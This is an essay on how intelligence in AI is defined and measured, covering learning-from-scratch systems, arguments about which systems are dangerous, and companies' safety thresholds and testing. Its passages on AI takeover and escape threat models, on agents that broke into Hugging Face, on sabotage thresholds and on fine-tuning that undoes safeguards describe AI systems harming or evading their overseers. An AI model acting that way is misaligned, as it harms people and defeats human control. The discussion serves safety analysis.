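Most of the difference probably comes from the prior, though the two systems also had different training goals. CompressARC's network treats a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it, reflects it, swaps its colours or reorders its examples. Some of its layers move a pattern by one cell, and others carry information across a whole row. The network treats black as the background and assumes that a colour missing from the puzzle will also be missing from the answer. Liao and Gu studied a separate set of 400 training puzzles while designing these features, but they never trained the network on those puzzles.

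CompressARC's developers believe that particular layers give it particular abilities, and its failures fit this explanation. It can crop a picture, fill in a gap or join dots with a line, but it has no layers designed for counting, rotating a shape, copying a shape to several places or planning a path, and it cannot do these things. In one puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, it extends the pattern correctly for a short distance, and the rest of its answer is guesswork.

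By Chollet's formula, CompressARC has very little experience (E) but a considerable prior (P), because its designers built it for this kind of puzzle. Liao and Gu report that a program with no training scored 40 percent on ARC's private puzzles by searching through hand-written rules, which shows how far a prior can go. CompressARC is more interesting because it finds each puzzle's rule by adjusting its weights, without its designers having written the rule down.

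CompressARC also falls short of the theory behind it. Liao and Gu do not count the network's 76,000 weights as part of the description, an omission they call "somewhat reckless". Even a large puzzle has only several thousand cells, so the network could store much of the puzzle in its weights without adding to the total it minimizes. That total is therefore not really the length of the shortest description.

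### Tiny networks and a thousand examples

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) gave her network more data but still no pretraining. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights, compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek R1. It stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and then repeats both steps. During training, it learns from the errors that remain in the draft after each of up to 16 rounds.

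She trained one version on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 87.4 percent of 423,000 others. A network with 27 million weights that had to answer in a single pass solved none. Another version solved 85.3 percent of a set of difficult mazes, and a third scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Both ARC scores were higher than those of several large language models at the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though today's leading models do much better.

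The model's most general prior is that it should reach an answer by repeated revision. A more specific one concerns how the cells of a grid influence each other. In the usual design, called *self-attention*, the network works out from the contents of the cells which ones are relevant to which. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried giving each pair of positions a fixed connection, which the network learns once and then uses for every puzzle. The change had opposite effects on different tasks:

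| Task | Self-attention | Fixed connections |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Mazes | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 44.6% | 29.6% |

Fixed connections suit Sudoku, where two cells in the same row always constrain each other, but in a maze, whether one cell affects another depends on where the walls are. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that on larger grids the fixed connections also give the network too much capacity, so it overfits its few examples. A prior that helped with one kind of puzzle was useless for another, which illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem on a small scale.

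People's knowledge also entered through the training data. Jolicoeur-Martineau's program made 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku, which turned 1,000 examples into about a million. Whoever writes such a program has to know which changes leave a Sudoku valid. The program also made new versions of the ARC puzzles by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting and moving the grids. These are some of the same symmetries that Liao and Gu built into their network, so the two systems got similar information in different ways.

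On ARC, the model also trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it would have to solve. To measure how much training on other puzzles contributed, ARC Prize retrained the model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on only the test puzzles' examples. Liao and Gu report that it scored 31 percent, compared with 40.3 percent when it also trained on other puzzles. Most of the score therefore did not depend on what it learned from other puzzles.

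Researchers are still working out which parts of the design are necessary. ARC Prize found that repeated correction during training doubled the predecessor's accuracy, while the repeated revision between corrections added only about three percentage points. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a later model that has no separate draft answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks with many rounds of revision do well because they overfit less, but says she has no theory to support this.

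These networks reason without knowing any facts about the outside world, which counts against the idea that all reasoning needs broad knowledge. But each can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on. The Sudoku network can't solve a maze, and neither network could use a sentence that explained the rules. Mowshowitz's objection concerns thinking about a wide range of subjects, so these results don't answer it.

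### Training on data about nothing in particular

Karpathy says that a network develops its problem-solving procedures from patterns on the internet. If these patterns matter regardless of their subject, artificial data might work just as well. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) by training networks on the output of random computer programs.

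Grau-Moya and colleagues chose this data because Solomonoff's universal prior, M, describes how likely such programs are to produce each sequence. A network that learns to predict their outputs as well as possible must therefore predict as Solomonoff's method does, even though nobody calculates M. Because the network keeps receiving new sequences, it has to use the beginning of each one to work out what kind of program might have produced it, rather than memorize particular sequences. This is a form of in-context learning. The researchers found that larger networks did this better, and that some of the ability carried over to kinds of sequences that were not in the training data.

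The networks can only approximate the ideal. Some programs never finish, so the researchers have to stop programs after a certain time, which leaves out patterns that take long to compute. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the properties that make Solomonoff's method optimal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the method, concludes that there is no universal way of learning. These objections count against calling the networks universal predictors, but the training data do favour simple patterns, and a network could still learn something useful about prediction in general.

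In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested whether pre-training on processed random noise has practical benefits. He passed the noise repeatedly through neural networks with random weights. Each pass can add some structure, as a few simple rules can turn random dots into stripes. He then trained a model to predict the results. The model could make useful predictions about several other kinds of data before it had trained on any of them, and larger models did better. When he then trained the pre-trained model on real data, it learned faster and generalized better than one that started from random weights.

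Bloem achieved the separation that Karpathy wants by training a model on data that contained no facts about the world, so there were none to remove afterward. But the model no longer learns from scratch after this training, because it has become skilled at finding patterns. It also knows no language, so it would still have to train on a great deal of text before anyone could ask it a question. The early training gives it a head start, but Bloem's results do not show that this could replace most of the training on text.

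### AlphaZero and the blank slate

An earlier dispute concerned AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in December 2017. AlphaZero was a successor to AlphaGo Zero and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind said that it learned *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate"), meaning that it started with random play and had no knowledge of a game except its rules. It studied no human games and had no table of openings, and nobody told it that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

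AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its weights so that its network would better predict who would win and which moves its own search would prefer. After four hours it was playing better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, whose developers had put a great deal of human chess knowledge into it. AlphaZero's training time was short, like that of the machine in the disputed case, which masters chess in an hour, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training, while a person who played ten a day for fifty years would play 182,500. Chollet's measure takes only the number of games into account, so by that measure AlphaZero learned very slowly.

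The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the phrase "tabula rasa" in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) because DeepMind's programs had a good deal built in. They had the rules, which let them work out exactly what position any move would lead to. They also had a procedure for searching through possible continuations, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which they did not learn from data. Their networks were laid out to match the board and treated a local pattern the same way wherever it appeared. AlphaGo Zero, but not AlphaZero, also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected.

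AlphaGo Zero's rating was much lower without its search procedure. Marcus concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to what they build into their systems, and he suggested ideas such as object, cause and place. Some of these resemble the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants.

Marcus was right that AlphaZero did not start as a blank slate, and no successful learner could. But most of the items on his list are not knowledge of how to play chess well. The same search procedure worked for all three games, and it would work for many others in which both players can see the whole board. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, showed that one item, the rules of the game, was less important than it seemed. MuZero looked ahead without the rules, having learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead. It matched AlphaZero at chess and learned to play dozens of video games,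 although DeepMind's software still supplied the legal moves in the current position.

### Which results concern learning from scratch

CompressARC, the Tiny Recursive Model and AlphaZero all started with random weights, so they are evidence about what a system can learn with no acquired knowledge. Each learned to solve problems that require several steps of reasoning, but none was both broad and quick to learn. CompressARC needed only a few examples because its designers had fitted its prior to one kind of puzzle. AlphaZero, whose prior suited a wider range of games, had to play tens of millions of matches. The machine in the disputed case would have to learn without human examples, as AlphaZero did, and with as little data as CompressARC, in subjects as different as chess and medicine.

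Merullo and colleagues tested only reasoning with less knowledge. Their model could still solve logic problems after it had lost many facts, but it had learned to solve them by reading an enormous amount of text. This result does not show that the model could have learned logic without that text, just as H.M.'s good reasoning after his operation does not show that he could have developed it without ever remembering anything.

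Bloem's experiment has some bearing on both questions. His model started from random weights and first acquired a general skill at prediction, which then helped it learn about real data. If a model could learn medicine from a few textbooks after more training of this kind, Karpathy's claim that the core does not need the facts would be much better supported. So far, the training has only made learning somewhat faster, and the model still has to learn about the world from real text.

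## Which systems each definition marks as dangerous

CompressARC and AlphaZero started from random weights, and neither harmed anyone. People who worry about AI disagree about what to expect from a system that also starts from scratch but can learn many kinds of things quickly. Some would call it harmless when its engineers first switch it on, because it could not yet do anything, while others would find it more alarming than any chatbot.

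### Two arguments about the same machine

The *knowledge argument* concludes that the machine in the disputed case poses no threat:

1. A system can cause harm on a large scale only if it is competent at something difficult, such as breaking into well-defended computers or deceiving many people for months.
2. Competence of that kind requires a lot of knowledge.
3. The machine knows nothing when its engineers switch it on.
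4. It is therefore not a candidate for causing harm on a large scale.

The first premise leaves out accidents. A program connected to a dam's gates could cause harm by opening them at random, which requires no competence. The premise is more plausible for harm that people are trying to prevent.

The second premise needs correcting, because a program's competence can also come from its programmer. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread to thousands of computers and made many of them unusable. It learned nothing as it spread, since Morris had written its methods of breaking in beforehand. The premise should therefore be that such competence requires acquired knowledge or built-in skill. The machine in the disputed case has neither, so the argument still applies to it.

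The *learning argument* reaches a more worrying conclusion:

1. The machine learns very fast in almost any subject, including subjects that are useful for causing harm.
2. Once it is running, it will have access to material on those subjects.
3. Nobody will stop it before it has learned enough to cause harm on a large scale.
4. It will therefore soon be able to cause such harm, so learning capacity is what people should watch for.

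Only the first of these premises is about the machine's intelligence. The next two are about the people around it, and engineers could make either premise false by controlling what the machine reads or by switching off its learning in time.

Both arguments can be sound at once, because the knowledge argument concerns what a machine can do at a given moment, while the learning argument concerns what it could come to do over a period. A newly hatched crocodile cannot kill anyone today, but it could once it is grown. The arguments seem to conflict only if someone asks whether the machine is dangerous without specifying when.

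### A danger threshold of 80

Suppose a single scale measures how capable a system is of causing harm, and a system becomes dangerous at 80. An *assistant* is frozen at 60 and an *expert* at 90. A *learner* starts at 0 and gains 5 points a day.

| | Day 1 | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Expert | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Learner | 5 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

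On day 1 the order is expert, assistant, learner, and only the expert is over the threshold. On day 20 the order is learner, expert, assistant, and the assistant is the only one still below it. The learner's waiting time follows from a simple formula:

days until dangerous = (threshold − starting competence) / daily gain

For the learner this is (80 − 0) / 5 = 16 days. It would need 32 days if it learned half as fast, and four days if it started with the assistant's competence.

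Ranking the three systems by competence on day 1 would put the learner last, about two weeks before it became dangerous. The ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues would rank them roughly this way, because it mostly measures what a system can do now. Chollet's measure would put the learner first from the start. But the assistant and the expert would both score zero on it if they learned nothing in use, so an inspector using it could not tell the harmless one from the one that was already dangerous.

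Legg and Hutter's measure adds up results over time. A similar sum on this scale, with every day counted equally, gives the expert 1,800, the assistant 1,200 and the learner 1,050 after 20 days. The learner has the lowest total even though it is the most capable of the three on day 20. If it keeps improving at the same rate, its total overtakes the assistant's on day 24 and the expert's on day 36. Two evaluators with the same forecast would therefore disagree about which system to worry about if one looked 20 days ahead and the other looked 40.

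### Drexler's fixed releases

The learner becomes dangerous only because it keeps learning after its engineers switch it on. Drexler argues in a 2019 report that the usual definitions of superintelligence make people overlook the option of stopping this learning. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition of superintelligence in 2014. Both definitions describe competence, but human experts keep learning while they work, so readers tend to assume that a superintelligent machine would too.

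Drexler thinks this assumption leads to two mistakes. One is the belief that an intelligent system must keep changing, which would make it potentially unstable. The other is the belief that any system able to learn must have complicated internal states that people may not understand. Anyone who makes these mistakes will miss designs in which a development process does the learning and the released system stays the same.

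In such a design, many copies of a system send back records of their work. Developers combine the records, train a better version centrally, test it and distribute it. Self-driving cars are one of Drexler's examples of pooled experience. A car can download what other cars have learned, without the study a person needs to learn what someone else knows. The development system does not have to change itself, because building a system with a new skill is a different task from acquiring the skill.

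In the illustration, if engineers froze the learner on day 10, it would stay at 50, and they could use as many copies as they liked. If they froze it on day 17, it would stay at 85. A frozen system can therefore still be dangerous, but what the engineers find out about it today will still be true next month.

Drexler's design moves learning capacity from the deployed model to the process that develops new models, without reducing it. A company that released a new frozen model every day, each 5 points better than the last, would reach 80 on the same day as the learner. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, at a pace with "no obvious limits". The advantage of his design is that someone has to approve each release and could refuse. Whether anyone would depends on the company and its competitors. Drexler also acknowledges that advanced AI services could help people build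 dangerous agents.

### Byrnes's learner from scratch

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the danger to come from a system that is still learning and that hardly anyone has noticed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) bases this on the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million similar units of roughly six layers each. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a fairly simple and very general learning method exists, and that researchers will sooner or later find it.

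Zador's evidence for innate wiring is a reason to doubt that the cortex starts out so uniform. Byrnes anticipates this kind of doubt and argues instead from the whole brain, whose design must still be simple enough to fit in the genome.

Byrnes's idea of advanced AI is close to the learning view. He thinks it is about being able to work out things it doesn't already know. He imagines a million very fast copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's. If someone asked them about cryptocurrency, they might know nothing because it had never come up in their training. They would then spend a day, which for them would be like months or years, reading and trying out the code, and end up understanding it better than any human expert.

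His estimates are far from those of most researchers. He guesses that training such a system from random settings to the level of an adult would take a couple of weeks, and that it could run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take at most about 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

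If the table were drawn as a graph, Byrnes's line would stay near zero for years of obscure research and then rise almost vertically. He expects little or no release of the system before it is superintelligent, because training would be cheap enough not to require revenue and an engineer could achieve more by improving the current version than by preparing it for customers. Testing would also offer limited reassurance, because the system might later work out something it failed to understand during the test.

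The speed is the most doubtful part of this forecast. Human brains show that a general learner is possible, but they take many years to become useful, and other people teach them throughout. Byrnes answers the related claim that learners mostly imitate by citing Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. This is good evidence that people do more than imitate when they learn, but weaker evidence that a single learner could achieve as much in weeks, because the children developed the language together and later groups made its grammar more regular.

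Byrnes also states in the essay, without arguing for it, that he believes language models will never become superintelligent. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to draw a sharp line between language models and fast learners, since a trained language model worked out unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. If language models keep improving at this, the first very fast learner might already know a great deal. The learning argument would then apply with more force, because the system would start much closer to the threshold.

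### Sutskever's eager fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects a powerful system to lack most knowledge at first. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the term "AGI" had misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, he said, humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He compared the system he expects to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little, but its makers could send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error.

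Sutskever thinks such a learner is possible because people learn much better than current models. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He accepts that evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them, and people learn those well too. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not only better priors. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on the older sense of number and space that Spelke attributes to infants.

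Sutskever's plan deliberately satisfies the second premise of the learning argument. The system is supposed to get lessons in every profession, and its competence at each will depend on where it has worked. Patel pointed out that if copies of the system learned different jobs and then combined what they had learned, the result could do every job in the economy, even if no copy improved its own design. People cannot merge their minds in this way. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but thought its speed was hard to predict because the world is large and different parts of it change at different rates.

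Byrnes and Sutskever describe similar learners, but Byrnes expects most of the learning to happen in a laboratory before anyone outside has heard of the system, while Sutskever expects much of it to happen at work, where employers and the public can watch. Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. This comparison is less reassuring for a system that learns on the job, because the system may keep changing after engineers correct a fault, whereas they can expect a repaired aeroplane to stay fixed.

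Both forecasts are consistent with the knowledge argument, because neither man expects a system to do harm while it knows nothing. A fifteen-year-old already speaks a language and knows how people behave, and Byrnes's system knows "a lot about a lot" by the time it is superintelligent.

### Whether power lies in content or architecture

How long a newcomer remains harmless depends partly on what makes an AI system powerful. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this from 2008 onwards. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years later, compares their predictions with what happened. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, rapid rise in one system's intelligence.)

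Hanson thought a system's power came mainly from its *content*, meaning what it has accumulated, and its computing resources. He admired Lenat's Cyc and took from Lenat the lesson that "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". If he was right, a learner with no content would stay weak for a long time, and systems would become powerful by exchanging content, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest.

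Yudkowsky thought power came mainly from architecture, meaning how a system thinks and learns. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. He also suggested testing how much a program like Cyc really knows by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc, he thought, would be left with a little simple mathematics. If Yudkowsky was right about architecture, a small group with a better design could overtake everyone else before they could respond.

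The dispute was partly about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that sharing would be difficult even for two systems running the same program. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, and their later thoughts would in effect be in different languages. It would be easier for each system to relearn everything from the raw data. He concluded that a system's improvements would tend to stay inside it, so one system could pull ahead.

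According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc was the wrong approach. It also says Hanson was right about sharing, since most developers now use the transformer architecture, and an improvement to it helps with speech, pictures and text. If two people fine-tune the same image generator in different ways, they can average the weights and get a sensible mixture of both. According to the review, Hanson was also closer to the truth on computing power. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its creators ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger.

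This verdict may be too kind to Hanson. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objects that Hanson was praising knowledge that people write by hand, and that his view would have implied that deep learning could not work. Deep learning did work, by combining what the two men had treated as alternatives. Language models contain a vast amount of knowledge, and a general learning method extracted almost all of it from data.

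Easy sharing has mixed consequences for safety. In the illustration, a learner that could load the assistant's weights on its first day would start at 60 and become dangerous in four days. But its competitors could load the same weights, which would reduce its lead. Yudkowsky's obstacle might apply again if the new learner had a different architecture, as Byrnes expects, because it could not use a transformer's weights directly. It could still ask the transformer questions and read the answers.

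### What could slow a fast learner

The illustration assumes that the learner gains 5 points every day, whatever it has to learn from. *Limits to Learning*, an essay about how AI could become dominant, argues that this kind of assumption is wrong because learning requires data, and data take time to collect. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days, but it could play itself an unlimited number of times, and practice in the real world is limited. An AI system that wanted to take over the world would have no earlier attempts to learn from, and according to the essay, it would learn only by "trying and conspicuously failing".

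This is a strong objection for some kinds of harm. A system could read everything about how governments respond to attacks and still be wrong about how a particular government will respond to a particular attack. The objection is much weaker for breaking into computers, because an attacker can often install a copy of the target software and fail in private thousands of times, much as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. How much a learner gains in a day therefore depends on the subject as well as the learner.

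*Limits to Learning* also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes human power to culture accumulated over many generations. European explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothes. Hardly anyone would invent counting alone, and generations of Romans never replaced their clumsy numerals. The essay includes a thought experiment in which you choose between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

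The essay goes further, claiming that chimpanzees and humans hardly differ in individual intelligence and that humans merely have a stronger instinct to imitate. This is hard to accept. Chimpanzees raised in human homes heard plenty of speech but did not learn to talk. An instinct that lets a child learn so much more from the same surroundings is surely part of the child's learning capacity.

Without access to other people's discoveries, a learner would still be limited in what it could do. But humanity has written down a large part of its culture, and a machine that could read the internet would not have to rediscover counting. Good written instructions would have helped the explorers too. Henrich's evidence is therefore a reason to care about what a fast learner can read, not to expect it to stay weak.

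A more hopeful possibility is that the first systems to learn continually will do so slowly and clumsily. People may then see one improving and take precautions before a better one arrives. The learner in the illustration gives this kind of warning, because it matches the assistant's capability on day 12, four days before it reaches 80.

How much warning people get depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose another learner starts at 1 and doubles every day. After six days it is at 64, still below the threshold, and a day later it is at 128. It gets from 60 to 80 in about ten hours. Yudkowsky made the same point with a sphere of plutonium slightly past criticality, whose neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. Nobody knows whether AI systems would improve like this. Byrnes thinks they could go from unimpressive to superintelligent so fast that a few years of mediocre systems beforehand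 would not help much. Warning also requires someone outside the laboratory to see the early versions, which Sutskever wants to ensure and Byrnes doubts will happen.

### How far released systems learn during use

Companies mostly release their models as Drexler recommends, with weights that stay fixed until the next version. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from around August 2025, lists memory and continuous learning among the things current AI might lack, but calls even this debatable because ChatGPT already had a form of memory.

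That memory consists of saved notes, which let the system do things it could not do a few days earlier, although its weights have not changed. Such notes helped Astra a great deal within single games on ARC-AGI-3, but over months of work they could become too long, out of date or wrong.

Some developers have also shortened the time between versions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, from September 2025, describes the company Cursor's model for suggesting the next edit to a programmer's code. Cursor recorded which suggestions users accepted, trained the model on those choices and released new versions several times a day. Each version was frozen, so this is still Drexler's design. But with only hours between versions, people have little time to examine each one, and the difference from a system that learns continuously becomes small. Cursor's model had a narrow job, and it is not evidence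 that companies update their most capable models this quickly.

Released systems learn a little during use, but none of them learns from scratch. Companies also learn a lot from how people use these systems. The closest released system to Sutskever's fifteen-year-old is a trained model with saved notes, although it knows far more than any teenager and learns much less from a day at work.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were trained models with a lot of knowledge about computing, as the knowledge argument would lead one to expect. This is little evidence against the learning argument, because nobody has yet built a system that learns broadly and quickly from scratch and could have caused an incident.

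### Aims and agency

Knowing exactly how competent a system is and how fast it learns is not enough to tell whether it would do harm, because that also depends on its goals and on whether it acts on its own. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, one brilliant system could have the sole goal of proving theorems, while another just as brilliant could have the goal of controlling every computer on Earth. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely.

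Drexler finds some reassurance in the thesis, because if any goal is possible, so are limited ones, such as translating a document and stopping. He also doubts that an intelligent system needs goals in the world. Animals had to act in the world to survive, so their intelligence evolved together with *agency*, the tendency to pursue aims through one's own actions. Drexler lists agency as necessary for evolved organisms but optional for engineered systems.

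*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to understand the world without having goals. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so that the system does not become overconfident in a single theory. The paper suggests using it to speed up research and to check the behaviour of AI agents that do have goals.

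A Scientist AI might know more than any person and learn quickly from new data, so both the knowledge view and the learning view would count it as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure might not, because understanding raises a system's score only if it leads to reward. The measure favours systems that pursue goals, which could make it a better guide to danger, but it doesn't measure which goals a system would pursue outside the test. An agent that would cure diseases and one that would build weapons could get the same score.

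A system without aims of its own can still be dangerous because of the people who use it. Someone could ask the expert in the illustration for help with an attack, and its competence of 90 would then serve that person's aims. People could also build an agent by combining a Scientist AI with a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports the result. The Scientist AI itself would be no more intelligent than before.

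## What safety tests, legal thresholds and data filtering measure

Before AI companies release a powerful model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm. These tests measure competence at particular dangerous tasks, such as planning an attack on a computer network. Learning capacity is relevant mainly when testers train the model further, or when a rule concerns the pace of AI research.

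### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers start from a particular harm and ask what currently makes it difficult. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of harm, OpenAI sets a *threshold*, the abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely. Testers then write safer tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, such as questions about solving laboratory problems.

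OpenAI's testers try to get the best performance they can from the model by using its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. If the automatic scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies.

The result applies to one model, with one set of tools, at one time. OpenAI treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people may later find better ways to use the same model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

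A frozen model at least stays the same after the test, but the imaginary learner that gained 5 points a day would have passed on its first day and then kept improving.

Scores can also reflect something other than knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless but related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

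### Testing what a model can be taught

If a company plans to publish a model's weights, OpenAI's framework recommends *fine-tuning* the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) before testing it. Anyone who downloads the weights could also fine-tune the model.

Fine-tuning may bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one, and the amount of training needed helps to tell which. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (a step is one adjustment of the weights) can consistently undo earlier safeguards that developers added after training. This suggests that the dangerous knowledge was still in the weights. If a model needs many thousands of steps, it is more likely to be learning something new.

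Suppose two models both score 25 percent on a four-option test. After fine-tuning on the same 1,000 documents, one scores 30 percent and the other 80. Without the fine-tuning, testers would have rated them equal. A test that includes fine-tuning comes closer to measuring learning capacity than anything else in current practice, although it covers only one subject and one way of teaching it.

### Two companies' thresholds

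Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out the company's thresholds. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework its foundation in May, when it published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

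| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training | Gives significant help to people with basic technical training |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need |
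| Cyber attack | *High:* automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | No separate threshold |
| AI research | *High:* helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. *Critical:* fully automates AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |

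The thresholds for weapons and cyber attack concern competence in a field. The AI research thresholds do too, since a frozen model could do excellent research with what it learned in training. But AI research can produce systems that are more competent in every other field, and Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations that use them. The threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what they let it access, neither of which is a fact about the system's intelligence.

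Anthropic's test of doubled speed measures a rate of improvement, specifically whether one year brings as much progress as two normally would. If progress normally multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 each year, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. This is closer to learning capacity than a score for a single model, but the improvement is in the company's whole development process, including its staff. Drexler also argued in 2019 that the learning takes place in the development process.

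The machine in the disputed case would not meet any of the competence thresholds in the morning. But both policies allow for forecasts. OpenAI wants extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level, and Anthropic would act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Engineers who understood how fast the machine learned could therefore take precautions before its first lesson, though test scores alone would give them no reason to.

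They would also have to decide when to test it again. OpenAI's framework covers new models and updates with unexpectedly large gains, but a machine that learns all the time has no separate updates. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The imaginary learner became dangerous in 16 days, which is shorter than either period, although the company could act before it publishes.

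### Perplexity as a shared scale

OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested basing these limits partly on *perplexity*, which it called its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

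perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely words.

An untrained network that gave 50,000 word pieces equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,000. The machine in the disputed case would score about as badly in the morning, so a limit based on perplexity would not apply to it. In a trained model, better knowledge, reasoning and in-context learning can all lower perplexity, and the figure does not show which did. Unlike IQ, which compares people of the same age, perplexity is not adjusted for how much text a model was trained on.

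OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

### The European Union's definition

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that companies' own policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other developers can build into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

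Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition). The developer can try to rebut this presumption.

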